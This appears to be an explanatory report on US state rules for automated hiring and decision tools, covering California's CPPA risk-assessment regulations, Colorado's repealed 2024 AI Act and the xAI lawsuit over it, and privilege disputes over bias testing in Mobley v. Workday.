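California employers must also keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years, according to Akin Gump's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). An applicant's lawyer may therefore be able to compare selection rates even if the employer never did.

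HB 3773, which took effect on 1 January 2026, amended the Illinois Human Rights Act to prohibit discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and to require employers to disclose certain uses of AI (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). It does not require a bias audit like New York's, but an employer that does not test will find it hard to know whether it is breaking the ban.

### Whether test results can be used against the company

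A company that tests its system may create evidence against itself. If an internal report shows a ratio of 0.70 and the employer keeps using the tool, a rejected applicant could cite the report as proof that the employer knew about the disparity. Companies therefore often involve lawyers in the testing, hoping that attorney-client privilege will keep the results out of court. The privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice.

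*Mobley v. Workday* has tested how far that protection goes. Workday sells HR software that many large employers use to screen applicants. The plaintiffs, who sued in 2023, allege that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and people over 40. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and the federal Americans with Disabilities Act, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. The disability claim is that the software can reject people because of indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. A paired test that changed only names would not detect such rejections. Workday denies the allegations and says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

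The plaintiffs asked for the data behind Workday's bias testing, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on 29 May 2026. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she held that privilege protected the data because Workday's attorneys had curated it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had told the court that it did the testing to get legal advice, not for a business purpose, and that it had never submitted the results to a regulator.

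Other companies may not get the same protection. An employer that tests every month as part of routine quality checks and sends the results to its product team would find it much harder to argue that the purpose was legal advice. Even Workday had to hand over the historical data underlying its bias audits, according to a PYMNTS summary of an article by three lawyers. Nor would the protection keep confidential the summary that an employer publishes under Local Law 144.

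Privilege also conflicts with using tests as a defense. An employer that wants credit for its testing under California's rules has to show the results to the court, and courts generally do not let a party rely on favorable results while keeping related ones secret. The employer may therefore have to decide early whether to keep a particular test privileged or use it in its defense.

Colorado's 2024 Act would have reduced the risk somewhat. It exempted self-testing from the definition of algorithmic discrimination and provided that a company would not waive privilege by giving protected material to the attorney general. But it did not make test results inadmissible in a lawsuit by an applicant.

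Some companies may conclude that not testing is safer. That could work for a while if nobody outside has the data. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court held that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data because its contracts give the customers ownership, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). In an earlier order, the court accepted Workday's statement that it had no group membership information for the data used to evaluate the models for bias (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Plaintiffs who sue a vendor may therefore struggle to calculate selection rates.

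An employer is less able to avoid scrutiny, because it holds its own hiring records and may have to produce them. If the records show a large gap between groups, an employer that never examined its tool will have to justify using it, and a disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent to discriminate. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argues that this liability gives developers a good reason to test for discriminatory results and adjust their systems. The argument is weaker in Texas, where the AI law requires intent and a company that has not tested may be hard to sue. Elsewhere, an employer that tests early can correct the tool before it rejects thousands of people, which reduces the harm and the number of possible claims.

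## How mandatory assessments were delayed, challenged and withdrawn, 2024 to 2026

Colorado's 2024 Act would have made employers assess their hiring tools even if no applicant had sued them. Within a month of its signing, the governor, the attorney general and the Act's main sponsor all called for changes. Nearly two years later, xAI and the US Justice Department asked a court to strike it down.

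### From signature to repeal in Colorado

The Act passed by 41 votes to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May 2024. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), he urged industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the Act took effect. He wrote that the Act created a "complex compliance regime" (Seyfarth, 2024) and worried that a patchwork of state rules would hamper innovation. He also objected that the Act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, an objection the Justice Department later turned into a constitutional claim.

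According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced in June 2024 that they wanted to revise it and "minimize unintended consequences". They favored focusing on developers instead of small deployers, and investigating problems after the fact instead of requiring disclosures in advance. The impact assessment was in doubt from then on, because it required deployers to act in advance.

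A legislative task force reported in February 2025 that its members agreed on some changes but were firmly divided on others, including the duty of reasonable care and the exemption for small businesses. Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 25-318 to narrow the Act in the last weeks of the 2025 session, but could not win enough agreement and had a committee drop it on 5 May. The same day, Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three of the state's members of Congress asked legislators to delay the Act until January 2027, but the session ended without a delay.

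In August Weiser described the Act as "really problematic", and Polis called a special session partly to deal with it. Legislators could not agree on how to divide liability between the companies that make AI systems and those that use them. If the ranking software in the hiring example discriminated because of its underlying language model, the employer would want the vendor and the model maker to share the cost, and those companies would answer that they did not control how the employer used the software. The legislature instead passed Senate Bill 25B-004, which only moved the Act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

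In March 2026, a working group convened by the governor proposed a replacement that included terms on liability. Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) described the bill's support as broad and bipartisan. Rodriguez was again a sponsor. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026), the new law dropped the impact assessments, the risk management programs and the duty of reasonable care. It relies mainly on notices and documentation instead.

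### The lawsuit by xAI and the Justice Department

xAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that makes the Grok language model, sued Weiser in federal court in Denver on 9 April 2026. It made six claims under four parts of the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

xAI argues that the duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination would violate its free speech rights by forcing it to change Grok's answers to fit the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It argues that Colorado violated the Commerce Clause by regulating business in other states, because the Act protected any Colorado resident wherever the AI system was built or used. It also calls the Act unconstitutionally vague because it did not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination". xAI's equal protection claim is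 that the Act prohibited some differential treatment while permitting discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

To show that the Act applied to it, the company told the court that Grok was a high-risk system because customers relied on it in consequential decisions. Its examples included recruiters who screen résumés and mortgage brokers who speed up loan approvals. The Act did not make clear whether a customer's use could make a general-purpose model high-risk, which supports the claim that the Act was vague.

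The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Federal law entitles it to intervene in equal protection cases that the US attorney general certifies as important to the public, and Colorado did not oppose the request. The department argued that the Act was unlawful because it required AI companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex while exempting some discrimination intended to advance diversity. In its complaint, quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it argued that deployers facing liability would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

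The Act required reasonable care rather than equal selection rates, so it did not compel employers to adjust scores by race or sex, but there was a real risk that a nervous company might do so. Suppose an employer finds that its tool recommends 30% of applicants from one group and 21% from another. The quickest remedy is to add points to the second group's scores, which would mean treating applicants differently because of their race or sex. The employer could instead look for the cause. If the tool penalizes employment gaps that have no bearing on the job, the employer can remove that penalty for everyone.

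Colorado has not answered these claims in court. Its answer was due on 12 June 2026, but the court suspended the deadline before then. Attorney General Weiser's office declined to comment when the federal government intervened, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The complaint put Weiser in an awkward position by quoting his criticisms of the Act.

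The state would have had reasonable arguments. The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only unlawful treatment or impact, so Colorado could have argued that it was enforcing existing standards and not a new ideology. The diversity exemption was narrower than xAI's quotation suggests, because it applied only to using a system to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants. It would have covered an employer using AI to decide where to advertise a job so that more women applied, but not using AI to choose among the applicants. On interstate commerce, the Act applied to companies doing business in Colorado, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a California pork law's effects on producers in other states were not enough to strike it down. The vagueness claim would have been harder to answer, because many of the Act's terms had no clear meaning.

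xAI's lawsuit mainly challenged the Act's duty to prevent discrimination. The complaint also lists impact assessments among the Act's burdens, but the duty to complete them fell on deployers, and xAI sued as a developer. A law that required companies only to measure and record their results would avoid much of the equal protection argument, although a company could still object to the state making it write about its own risks.

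### What the enforcement order covers

Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung put the case on hold on 27 April at the parties' request. Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Colorado's attorney general from starting an investigation or other enforcement over violations of the 2024 Act, or of any law replacing it "enacted during this legislative session", that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction. The injunction would block enforcement while the case continues.

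The order therefore also covers the 2026 Act. Polis signed the Act just after the session ended, so the state could argue that it was not "enacted" during the session. That argument is weak because the parties plainly meant whatever the legislature passed that spring.

Commentators disagree about when xAI must ask for the injunction. The order sets the deadline at 28 days from the "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation" replacing or amending it. HR Dive (2026), a trade publication, took this to mean that either new rules or a new law would start the 28 days, which would put the deadline at 11 June 2026, four weeks after Polis signed the replacement. The law firms Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, and Baker McKenzie (2026) tie the deadline to the attorney general's rules, which Baker McKenzie says may implement either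 the 2024 Act or its successor.

The law firms' reading is more convincing, because the phrase "final adoption" suits rules better than legislation and the parties wanted to avoid paying for litigation over a law that might change. The docket is also consistent with that reading, since as of 16 November 2026 it contained no injunction motion and no sign that anyone had complained of a missed deadline. The only activity since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

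The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says the office must adopt rules before 1 January 2027. If it did so on 15 December, xAI's motion would be due by 12 January. If the court then ruled on 1 April, the order would cover violations through 15 April. The attorney general could not pursue those violations even after the ruling, because the order depends on when a violation occurred.

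The order may not protect companies other than xAI, although its wording is not limited to xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the state would not enforce the law at all in the meantime, but Jenner & Block describes an agreement not to enforce it "against xAI". A hiring vendor could cite the order's wording, but it is not a party to the case or to the agreement behind the order. The court could also change the order if xAI never filed its motion. The order does not affect other statutes, so the state can still enforce the Colorado Privacy Act's assessment duty against a landlord that profiles tenants.

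xAI will probably have to rewrite its complaint, which the order allows. Most of what it attacked has gone, and an equal protection claim is harder to make against a law built on notices and documents. The company may also have to show that the 2026 Act applies to it, because a model maker now counts as a developer only in narrower circumstances. Its statement that recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés might help if it markets the model for that purpose.

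Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, won the November election to succeed Weiser as attorney general, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. Because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity, the case and the order will pass to her.

### Federal pressure on state AI laws

As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides state assessment laws. Congress twice declined to pass a broad ban on state AI rules in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one from a budget bill, and Congress later kept another out of the annual defense bill, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

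In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at preempting state AI regulation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025) describes a two-stage approach in which the administration first uses federal agencies and lawsuits, then seeks broader legislation. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state ones. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, but it missed that deadline.

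Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) notes that an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and that the order instead relies on litigation, agency guidance and conditions on federal funding. The task force began work in January 2026. The intervention in Colorado was the first federal attempt under the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

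Colorado's leaders had wanted to rewrite the Act since June 2024, and the governor's working group had published its proposal before xAI sued. The Justice Department intervened one week before legislators introduced the replacement. The lawsuit probably made a second postponement less attractive, but it does not explain why the state dropped assessments, which industry and the governor had opposed all along.

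Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that, after the repeal, a July 2026 administration proposal still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

In June, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*) and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). H.R. 9925, the House bill that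 would preserve state rules for deployers, is still pending.

Under either proposal, a landlord would probably still have to assess its scoring tool, but it is less clear whether a vendor that fine-tunes a model would have to do an assessment. Until Congress acts, both have to follow the state laws that apply to them.

### Virginia and Connecticut

Virginia nearly became the second state with a broad AI mandate. In February 2025, its legislature passed House Bill 2094, which would have required deployers of high-risk systems to complete impact assessments from July 2026. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March 2025. He argued that its framework was too rigid for a fast-changing industry, that it would burden small firms and startups without large compliance departments the most, and that existing discrimination and privacy laws already protected people. Virginia's privacy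 law, which the veto did not affect, still requires assessments of risky profiling.

Connecticut took three attempts to pass a broad AI bill. The state Senate passed bills in 2024 and 2025, but the House passed neither. The 2024 bill would have required impact assessments much like Colorado's. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, opposed both bills as a threat to innovation, so governors of both parties resisted mandatory assessments for similar reasons.

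A third bill became Public Act 26-15 when Lamont signed it on 2 June 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) sets out its timetable. Since 1 October 2026, employers cannot defend against a discrimination claim by saying that an automated system made the decision, and they must state in formal layoff notices whether AI or other technological change led to the cuts. Fuller disclosure duties for automated hiring tools begin on 1 October 2027, and developers must give deployers the information they need to comply.

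The duties Mills describes do not include impact assessments. Connecticut's assessment requirements therefore appear to come only from its privacy law, which covers a landlord's scoring of tenants but generally excludes job applicants. From late 2027, an employer using the ranking software in Connecticut will have to tell people about it. The employer apparently will not have to study whether the software treats them fairly, although it remains liable if the software discriminates.

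### The argument over requiring assessments

Industry groups argued that the legislature had not shown that a mandate was needed. In a letter asking Polis to veto the bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that legislators had rushed it without examining its effects on businesses and consumers or identifying gaps in existing law. After he signed it, trade associations warned in AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024) that it would harm companies "large and small", AI startups and the state's economy.

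Under the existing law they had in mind, an employer whose tool screens out older applicants can already face a discrimination claim. A second law that makes the employer write about that risk may add expense without adding a right. A company that is unsure what counts as a high-risk system must also pay lawyers to find out, even if the law turns out to require nothing of it.

Reliable figures on that expense are scarce. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber, objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state had offered no quantitative analysis of the cost of complying with the 2026 Act's rules. Colorado lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis of proposed rules, but only within five days of their publication. Even a good estimate for the 2026 rules would be little guide to the cost of the repealed mandate, which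 required different work.

Small firms would pay more per employee for an assessment, because the work depends mostly on the tool and hardly at all on the size of the company. If an assessment and its bias test took 80 hours of staff and legal time at $150 an hour, the total would be $12,000, or $200 per employee at a firm with 60 staff and $2 at one with 6,000. Colorado's exemption for deployers with fewer than fifty employees dealt with part of this problem, but a slightly larger firm would have borne the full cost every year. A vendor could have reduced that cost by preparing most of the assessment once for all its customers.

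Consumer, civil rights and labor groups start from the point that a rejected person can't tell whether a tool put them at a disadvantage. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 120 of 400 applicants from one group and 42 of 200 from another. It rejects 158 people in the second group, 18 more than it would have at the first group's rate. None of the 158 can tell whether theirs is one of those 18 rejections, because each sees only their own, perhaps with a plausible reason attached. Only someone with all the results, usually the employer or its vendor, can see the pattern.

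Telling applicants that software will score them does little to prevent discrimination, because someone who needs the job will apply anyway. An explanation after a rejection can help a person correct a wrong date or a missing qualification, but it does not reveal that the tool rejects one group more often, and by then the job may have gone to someone else. An assessment before the tool is used gives the employer a chance to find the problem before anyone loses an interview. The industry's point about existing law has a similar weakness, since people rarely sue over discrimination they have no reason to suspect.

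In October 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, continued their push in Colorado by asking the attorney general for stronger rules under the 2026 Act, according to EPIC.

Their argument shows that somebody should compare outcomes between groups. The 2024 Act's assessment may not have ensured this, because an employer that had measured nothing had no metrics to report. New York City's narrower mandate has produced few published audits, which illustrates the risk of leaving compliance unchecked.

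The industry's objections are much stronger against the Act's vague definitions and open-ended duty to prevent discrimination than against a simple requirement to calculate selection rates. An employer that already stores its applications and scores could calculate these rates at little cost wherever it also knows applicants' race, sex and age, and it would not have to guess what a legislature meant by "high-risk". Colorado's legislators dropped the seven-part assessment entirely without ever voting on that smaller duty on its own.

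## California's risk assessments, 2025 to 2028

California's assessment requirement was already in force when Colorado repealed its own in May 2026. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) had worked on the rules since 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the agency narrowed them significantly in May 2025 and that its board adopted the narrower version 5–0 that July. CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) announced that the state's Office of Administrative Law had approved the rules in September. They took effect on 1 January 2026.

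### Which companies the rules cover

The rules apply to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Zweifel-Keegan explains that the act covers a company that has annual revenue above about $28 million, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Government bodies and many nonprofits are not covered. A hiring vendor with $5 million in revenue and few customers could therefore be exempt while the employer using its software is covered.

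California counts job applicants and employees as consumers. Its exemptions for banks and insurers depend on the data involved. A bank may not have to assess a tool that uses only loan data exempt under federal financial privacy law, but it must assess one that rejects applicants for teller jobs.

### Six activities that trigger an assessment

CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) requires a risk assessment before a business starts any of these activities:

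- selling personal information, or sharing it for targeted advertising
- processing sensitive personal information, such as a person's racial or ethnic origin, immigration status, union membership, health or driver's license number
- using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for a significant decision
- using automated processing to infer traits such as ability, health or reliability from systematic observation of a job applicant, student or worker
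- using automated processing to infer such traits from someone's presence in a sensitive location, such as a hospital, union office or place of worship
- processing personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train technology for purposes such as facial recognition, emotion recognition or identity verification

A significant decision is a decision to provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or health care. Employment covers hiring, promotion, pay, dismissal and the assignment of work, so using software to assign warehouse shifts can count as a significant decision. The definition excludes advertising. The November 2024 draft also covered insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services, but CPPA removed them.

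### The three-part test of human involvement

Technology counts as ADMT only if it processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or "substantially replace", human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, the human reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
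- review and analyze the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

In the hiring example, the recruiter reads about fifty of 1,000 applications. The software is ADMT because its scores alone eliminate the other 950 people. A human chooses among the top fifty, and the recruiter scrolls past the remaining names and scores, but neither changes this because the unread résumés are relevant information.

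If the recruiter instead spent three minutes on each of the 1,000 applications, or fifty hours in total, the software would probably not be ADMT, provided that the recruiter understood the scores and was free to interview the person ranked 800th. The employer would have a much weaker case if the recruiter spent 18 seconds on each, or five hours in total. The rules set no minimum time, but CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which answers public comments, says that analyzing the output includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it.

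The first condition may be hard to meet. A recruiter can hardly interpret a three-point difference in scores without knowing whether the model might give the same résumé 62 today and 70 tomorrow. The employer would need the vendor's test results, or its own, to teach the recruiter what the scores mean.

The November 2024 draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" human decisions. CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) gave two spreadsheet examples. A company was using ADMT if it used a spreadsheet to find the common traits of its best managers, and then to identify which junior employees shared them and would be promoted. Using a spreadsheet to add up colleagues' evaluation scores before a manager decided whom to promote did not count as using ADMT. CPPA dropped both examples from the final rules, which exclude spreadsheets unless they replace human decision-making.

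Some commenters objected that the final definition would let companies escape the rules by adding a token reviewer, as they said companies had done under New York City's hiring law. They pointed out that people tend to over-rely on automated systems, and proposed requiring that reviewers have enough time and resources. CPPA answered that its test already requires real analysis and that a company cannot certify itself out of coverage. However, a company that decides its tool is not ADMT does not have to report that conclusion, so the agency may learn of a sham review only if it investigates. The résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues also supports the concern about over-reliance. Colorado's 2026 Act will reach more of these tools because it covers tools whose output materially influences a decision.

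Other commenters thought the test was still too broad. They wanted reviewers to consider only "necessary" information rather than all relevant information, and asked CPPA to exempt search software that recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates. CPPA refused both requests. It also declined to exempt AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent that screens applicants and emails the rejections itself would clearly be ADMT.

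### Whether another trigger still requires an assessment

An employer whose recruiter properly reviews every application avoids the ADMT trigger, but will often still need an assessment because the employer is likely to process sensitive information. Its application form may ask about race for equal opportunity records, and a résumé may mention a union post or an illness. The rules exempt some routine uses of sensitive information, such as paying wages and checking authorization to work, but the exemption refers to employees and contractors, not applicants. An employer that collects applicants' race only to test its software for bias would apparently need an assessment too.

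Such an assessment might reveal little about the ranking. A company must describe a system's logic and output only if it uses ADMT for a significant decision. The employer could therefore describe how it stores and protects data on race without explaining how the software scores people.

The trigger for systematic observation applies whether or not a human makes the final decision. The definition includes methodical video and audio recording, but not reading a résumé. If the employer recorded every interview and had software infer each applicant's aptitude from the footage, it would probably need an assessment even if a manager watched all the recordings.

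### What the assessment must contain

The company begins the assessment by stating the purpose of the processing, which it cannot describe in generic terms. "To improve hiring" would be too vague, but "to choose about fifty of 1,000 warehouse job applications for a recruiter to read" would be specific enough. The company then lists the categories of personal information, including sensitive information, and the minimum it needs for the purpose. The ranking software needs work history but probably not home addresses or photographs.

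Next, the company must describe how the processing works, including its methods and sources and how long it will keep the data. It must also describe how it deals with the people concerned, what it tells them, roughly how many people there are, and which other companies receive the data and why. If the vendor sends résumés to the model maker, the employer would have to include the model maker, at least by category. For ADMT, the description must also cover the system's logic, "including any assumptions or limitations of the logic", its output, and how the company will use that output to make the decision.

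The employer can explain the instructions, the inputs, the score and the cutoff, but it may be that nobody can explain exactly how a language model gave a particular résumé a score of 74. Unlike Colorado's 2024 Act, the California rules do not limit an assessment's contents to what the company reasonably knows. CPPA cited training on inaccurate or biased data as an example of a risk that can come from a system's logic, which suggests that the employer should at least ask about the training data. If the employer cannot find out what the data was, the most defensible course is to record that as a limitation, along with any groups for which nobody has tested the model.

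The company must then identify any benefits, including profit, to itself, consumers, others and the public. These must also be specific, such as saving the recruiter 45 hours per vacancy. Next, the company must identify the negative impacts on privacy and their sources and causes. CPPA's examples go well beyond data leaks and include unlawful discrimination, lost economic opportunities, lower pay based on profiling, and psychological harm. A company may choose which of the examples to consider, but an employer would struggle to defend leaving discrimination out of an assessment of hiring software.

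The company must also document the safeguards it plans to use. It may consider policies and training to ensure that the ADMT works and does not unlawfully discriminate, but it does not have to adopt them. The November 2024 draft would have required a company to identify whether it had evaluated the ADMT on both points. Without that requirement, a company can complete a California assessment without running a bias test. Colorado's privacy rules, by contrast, require a yearly fairness evaluation for significant decisions.

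Finally, the company records whether it will go ahead with the processing, who provided the information, and who reviewed or approved the assessment and when. It need not name lawyers who gave legal advice. Employees whose work includes the processing must take part in the assessment, and outsiders such as bias experts or consumer groups may. At least one of the people who approve the assessment must have authority to help decide whether the processing starts, so a compliance officer with no authority over hiring software could not approve the software's assessment alone.

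A company must identify the benefits and negative impacts but may leave them out of the written report. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency stopped requiring companies to document them to make the rules simpler for businesses. A regulator who asks for the report might therefore see the company's safeguards and its decision to proceed, but not the harms it considered. A careful company would write the harms down anyway, because otherwise it would struggle to show that it had weighed them.

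### How a company weighs benefits against harms

The company has to determine whether the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits to consumers, the business, others and the public, but the rules provide no formula. For example, the ranking software might save 45 hours of a recruiter's time per vacancy at $40 an hour, or $1,800, but reject 18 more people from one group than it would at the other group's rejection rate. The employer must weigh its own savings against those applicants' losses without a common unit.

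The final rules also leave unclear what happens if the risks outweigh the benefits. The November 2024 draft prohibited the processing in that case, but the final rules describe "restricting or prohibiting" it as the goal of a risk assessment. Commenters complained that this turned a ban into an aspiration. CPPA replied that it had adopted the statute's wording and could still take enforcement action, but it did not say that proceeding would by itself be a violation.

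A company that used personal information despite finding that the risks outweighed the benefits would still have to comply with another part of the rules, which requires the use to be reasonably necessary and proportionate, taking into account the negative impacts and the safeguards. The company's own finding would be strong evidence against it. Colorado's privacy rules are clearer because they require the assessment to demonstrate that the benefits outweigh the risks.

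### What suppliers must tell their customers

A business that makes ADMT available to another business for a significant decision must provide "all facts available to the business" that the customer needs for its own assessment. This duty applies only to ADMT trained using personal information. CPPA added the word "available" to clarify that suppliers do not have to provide information they do not have. It also removed a duty to explain the technology's limitations in plain language, which would have applied to suppliers of AI more generally.

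The hiring vendor would have to disclose its own bias tests, known weaknesses and other relevant facts, but not details of the model's training that the model maker had kept from it. The CPPA says the CCPA does not require a business to disclose trade secrets in risk assessments, so the vendor might also withhold its exact instructions.

The vendor could argue that it has no obligation because it did no training itself. The section's title supports that argument, since it refers to businesses that process personal information to train ADMT. But the text requires only that the ADMT was "trained using personal information", and a large language model almost certainly was. If the vendor processes applications for the employer as a service provider, the employer may also be able to get the test results under the service provider rules, which cover information or facts in the provider's "possession,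 custody, or control".

Whether a product is ADMT also depends on how the customer uses it. If one employer leaves 950 applications unread and another reads them all, a vendor could have to give the facts needed for a risk assessment to the first but not the second. Giving both the same documents would be simpler.

The duty probably does not apply to the model maker in the hiring example, because the model maker supplies its model to the vendor, and the vendor does not make decisions about applicants. The duty would be more likely to apply if an employer licensed the model directly and the model maker had advertised it for hiring.

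A model maker might need its own assessment under the training trigger, which covers personal information that a business "intends to use" to train ADMT for significant decisions. Intent includes permitting others to use the information and advertising the use. The November 2024 draft had also applied to technology that was only capable of such uses and had named large language models, but CPPA removed both provisions. Some commenters still feared that the words "permits others to use" would bring in general-purpose models. CPPA replied that a business shows the relevant intent by permitting others to use *consumers' personal information* for training. On that reading, a model maker does not need an assessment just because customers build hiring tools on its finished model, since they receive the model and not the data behind it. It would need one if it trained a version on résumés and sold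 it to rank applicants without human review.

A vendor that fine-tunes a model on past applications for that purpose is clearly training it. It is less clear whether putting twenty scored résumés into the model's instructions as examples counts as training. The definition of training includes teaching a technology "to generate a desired output", but most of the examples it gives involve changing the algorithm or the way it learns.

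### Dates, updates and the executive who must attest

| Date | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | An assessment before a business starts any new activity on the list of triggers |
| 1 January 2027 | Notices, opt-outs and access to information for people subject to ADMT in significant decisions |
| 31 December 2027 | Assessments of activities that began before 2026 and are continuing |
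| 1 April 2028 | First submission to the agency, covering assessments from 2026 and 2027 |
| 1 April 2029 and each later year | Submission covering any assessments from the previous year |

An employer that has used its ranking software since 2025 has until the end of 2027 to assess it, but one that started using such software in March 2026 should have finished the assessment before then.

The company must review each assessment at least every three years. It must also update the assessment as soon as feasible, and within 45 days, after a change that creates new negative impacts, makes existing ones more likely or more serious, or weakens the safeguards. If the vendor moved to a new model on 1 March 2028 and the model penalized gaps in employment more heavily, the employer would have until 15 April to update its assessment. If the new model made nothing worse, the employer would not have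 to update the assessment, but it would have to test the model to know that. The company must keep every version for as long as the processing continues or for five years after completing the assessment, whichever is longer.

The yearly submission gives the number of assessments for each type of activity, the categories of personal information involved, and a contact, but does not include the assessments themselves. It must come from a member of the executive management team who is directly responsible for the company's compliance with the assessment rules, knows enough about the assessment to provide accurate information, and has authority to submit it. The executive attests under penalty of perjury that the company conducted the assessments and that the submitted information is true, but does not attest to the assessments' quality. An earlier version of the rules would have required an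 executive to certify that they had reviewed, understood and approved every assessment, and would have required companies to submit abridged copies.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) or the attorney general can demand a company's full risk assessment reports at any time, and the company has 30 days to provide them. The CPPA must publish a summary of the assessments that companies file. The rules do not guarantee confidentiality, so the exceptions in California's public records law would determine whether the public could obtain a report from the CPPA.

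One assessment can cover a set of similar activities that present similar risks. A business can also reuse an assessment from another state if it adds anything else California requires. The CPPA based its example on Colorado's privacy rules, which should help a landlord with tenants in both states.

### What changes for ADMT in January 2027

From 1 January 2027, a business using ADMT for a significant decision will have to tell people beforehand what the technology is for and how it works. It will generally have to let them opt out, and explain on request how the system processed their information and what the outcome was. For the ranking software, the explanation must let an applicant understand how the model produced the score. The reasons the model writes alongside the score may be inaccurate, so the employer should not simply pass them on as the explanation.

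The employer will not have to offer an opt-out if it uses the software solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the software "works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate". An earlier draft required the employer to evaluate the software before relying on this exception. Under the final rules, the software must meet the standard, but the employer doesn't have to test it. The exception still gives employers a better reason to test than anything in the assessment itself, because if the software later proves discriminatory, the exception never applied and the employer should have been offering opt-outs all along.

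Landlords and lenders have no similar exception. A landlord who uses a language model to reject tenants without human involvement must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who understands the output, considers the tenant's evidence and can overturn the decision.

### Disputes over authority and cost

CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the November 2024 draft exceeded the agency's authority and encroached on the work of the legislature and governor. Later commenters argued more narrowly that the CCPA authorizes rules only on the use of ADMT, not on its training. CPPA answered that it can require risk assessments for any processing that presents a significant risk to privacy, and that training can leak people's data. The answer is convincing on authority, because the power to require assessments is separate from the power to regulate ADMT.

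Narrowing the rules roughly halved the estimated ten-year cost of the whole package, from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Cybersecurity audits make up 71% of the new total, while risk assessments account for $621 million and the ADMT duties for $448 million, so dropping risk assessments altogether would have saved businesses comparatively little. CPPA expects the ADMT duties to apply to 5,233 firms, or 10% of covered businesses, at about $86,000 per firm over the decade. These figures are rough because the agency based the 10% on its own knowledge of how businesses use ADMT.

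## Colorado's replacement law and its draft rules for 2027

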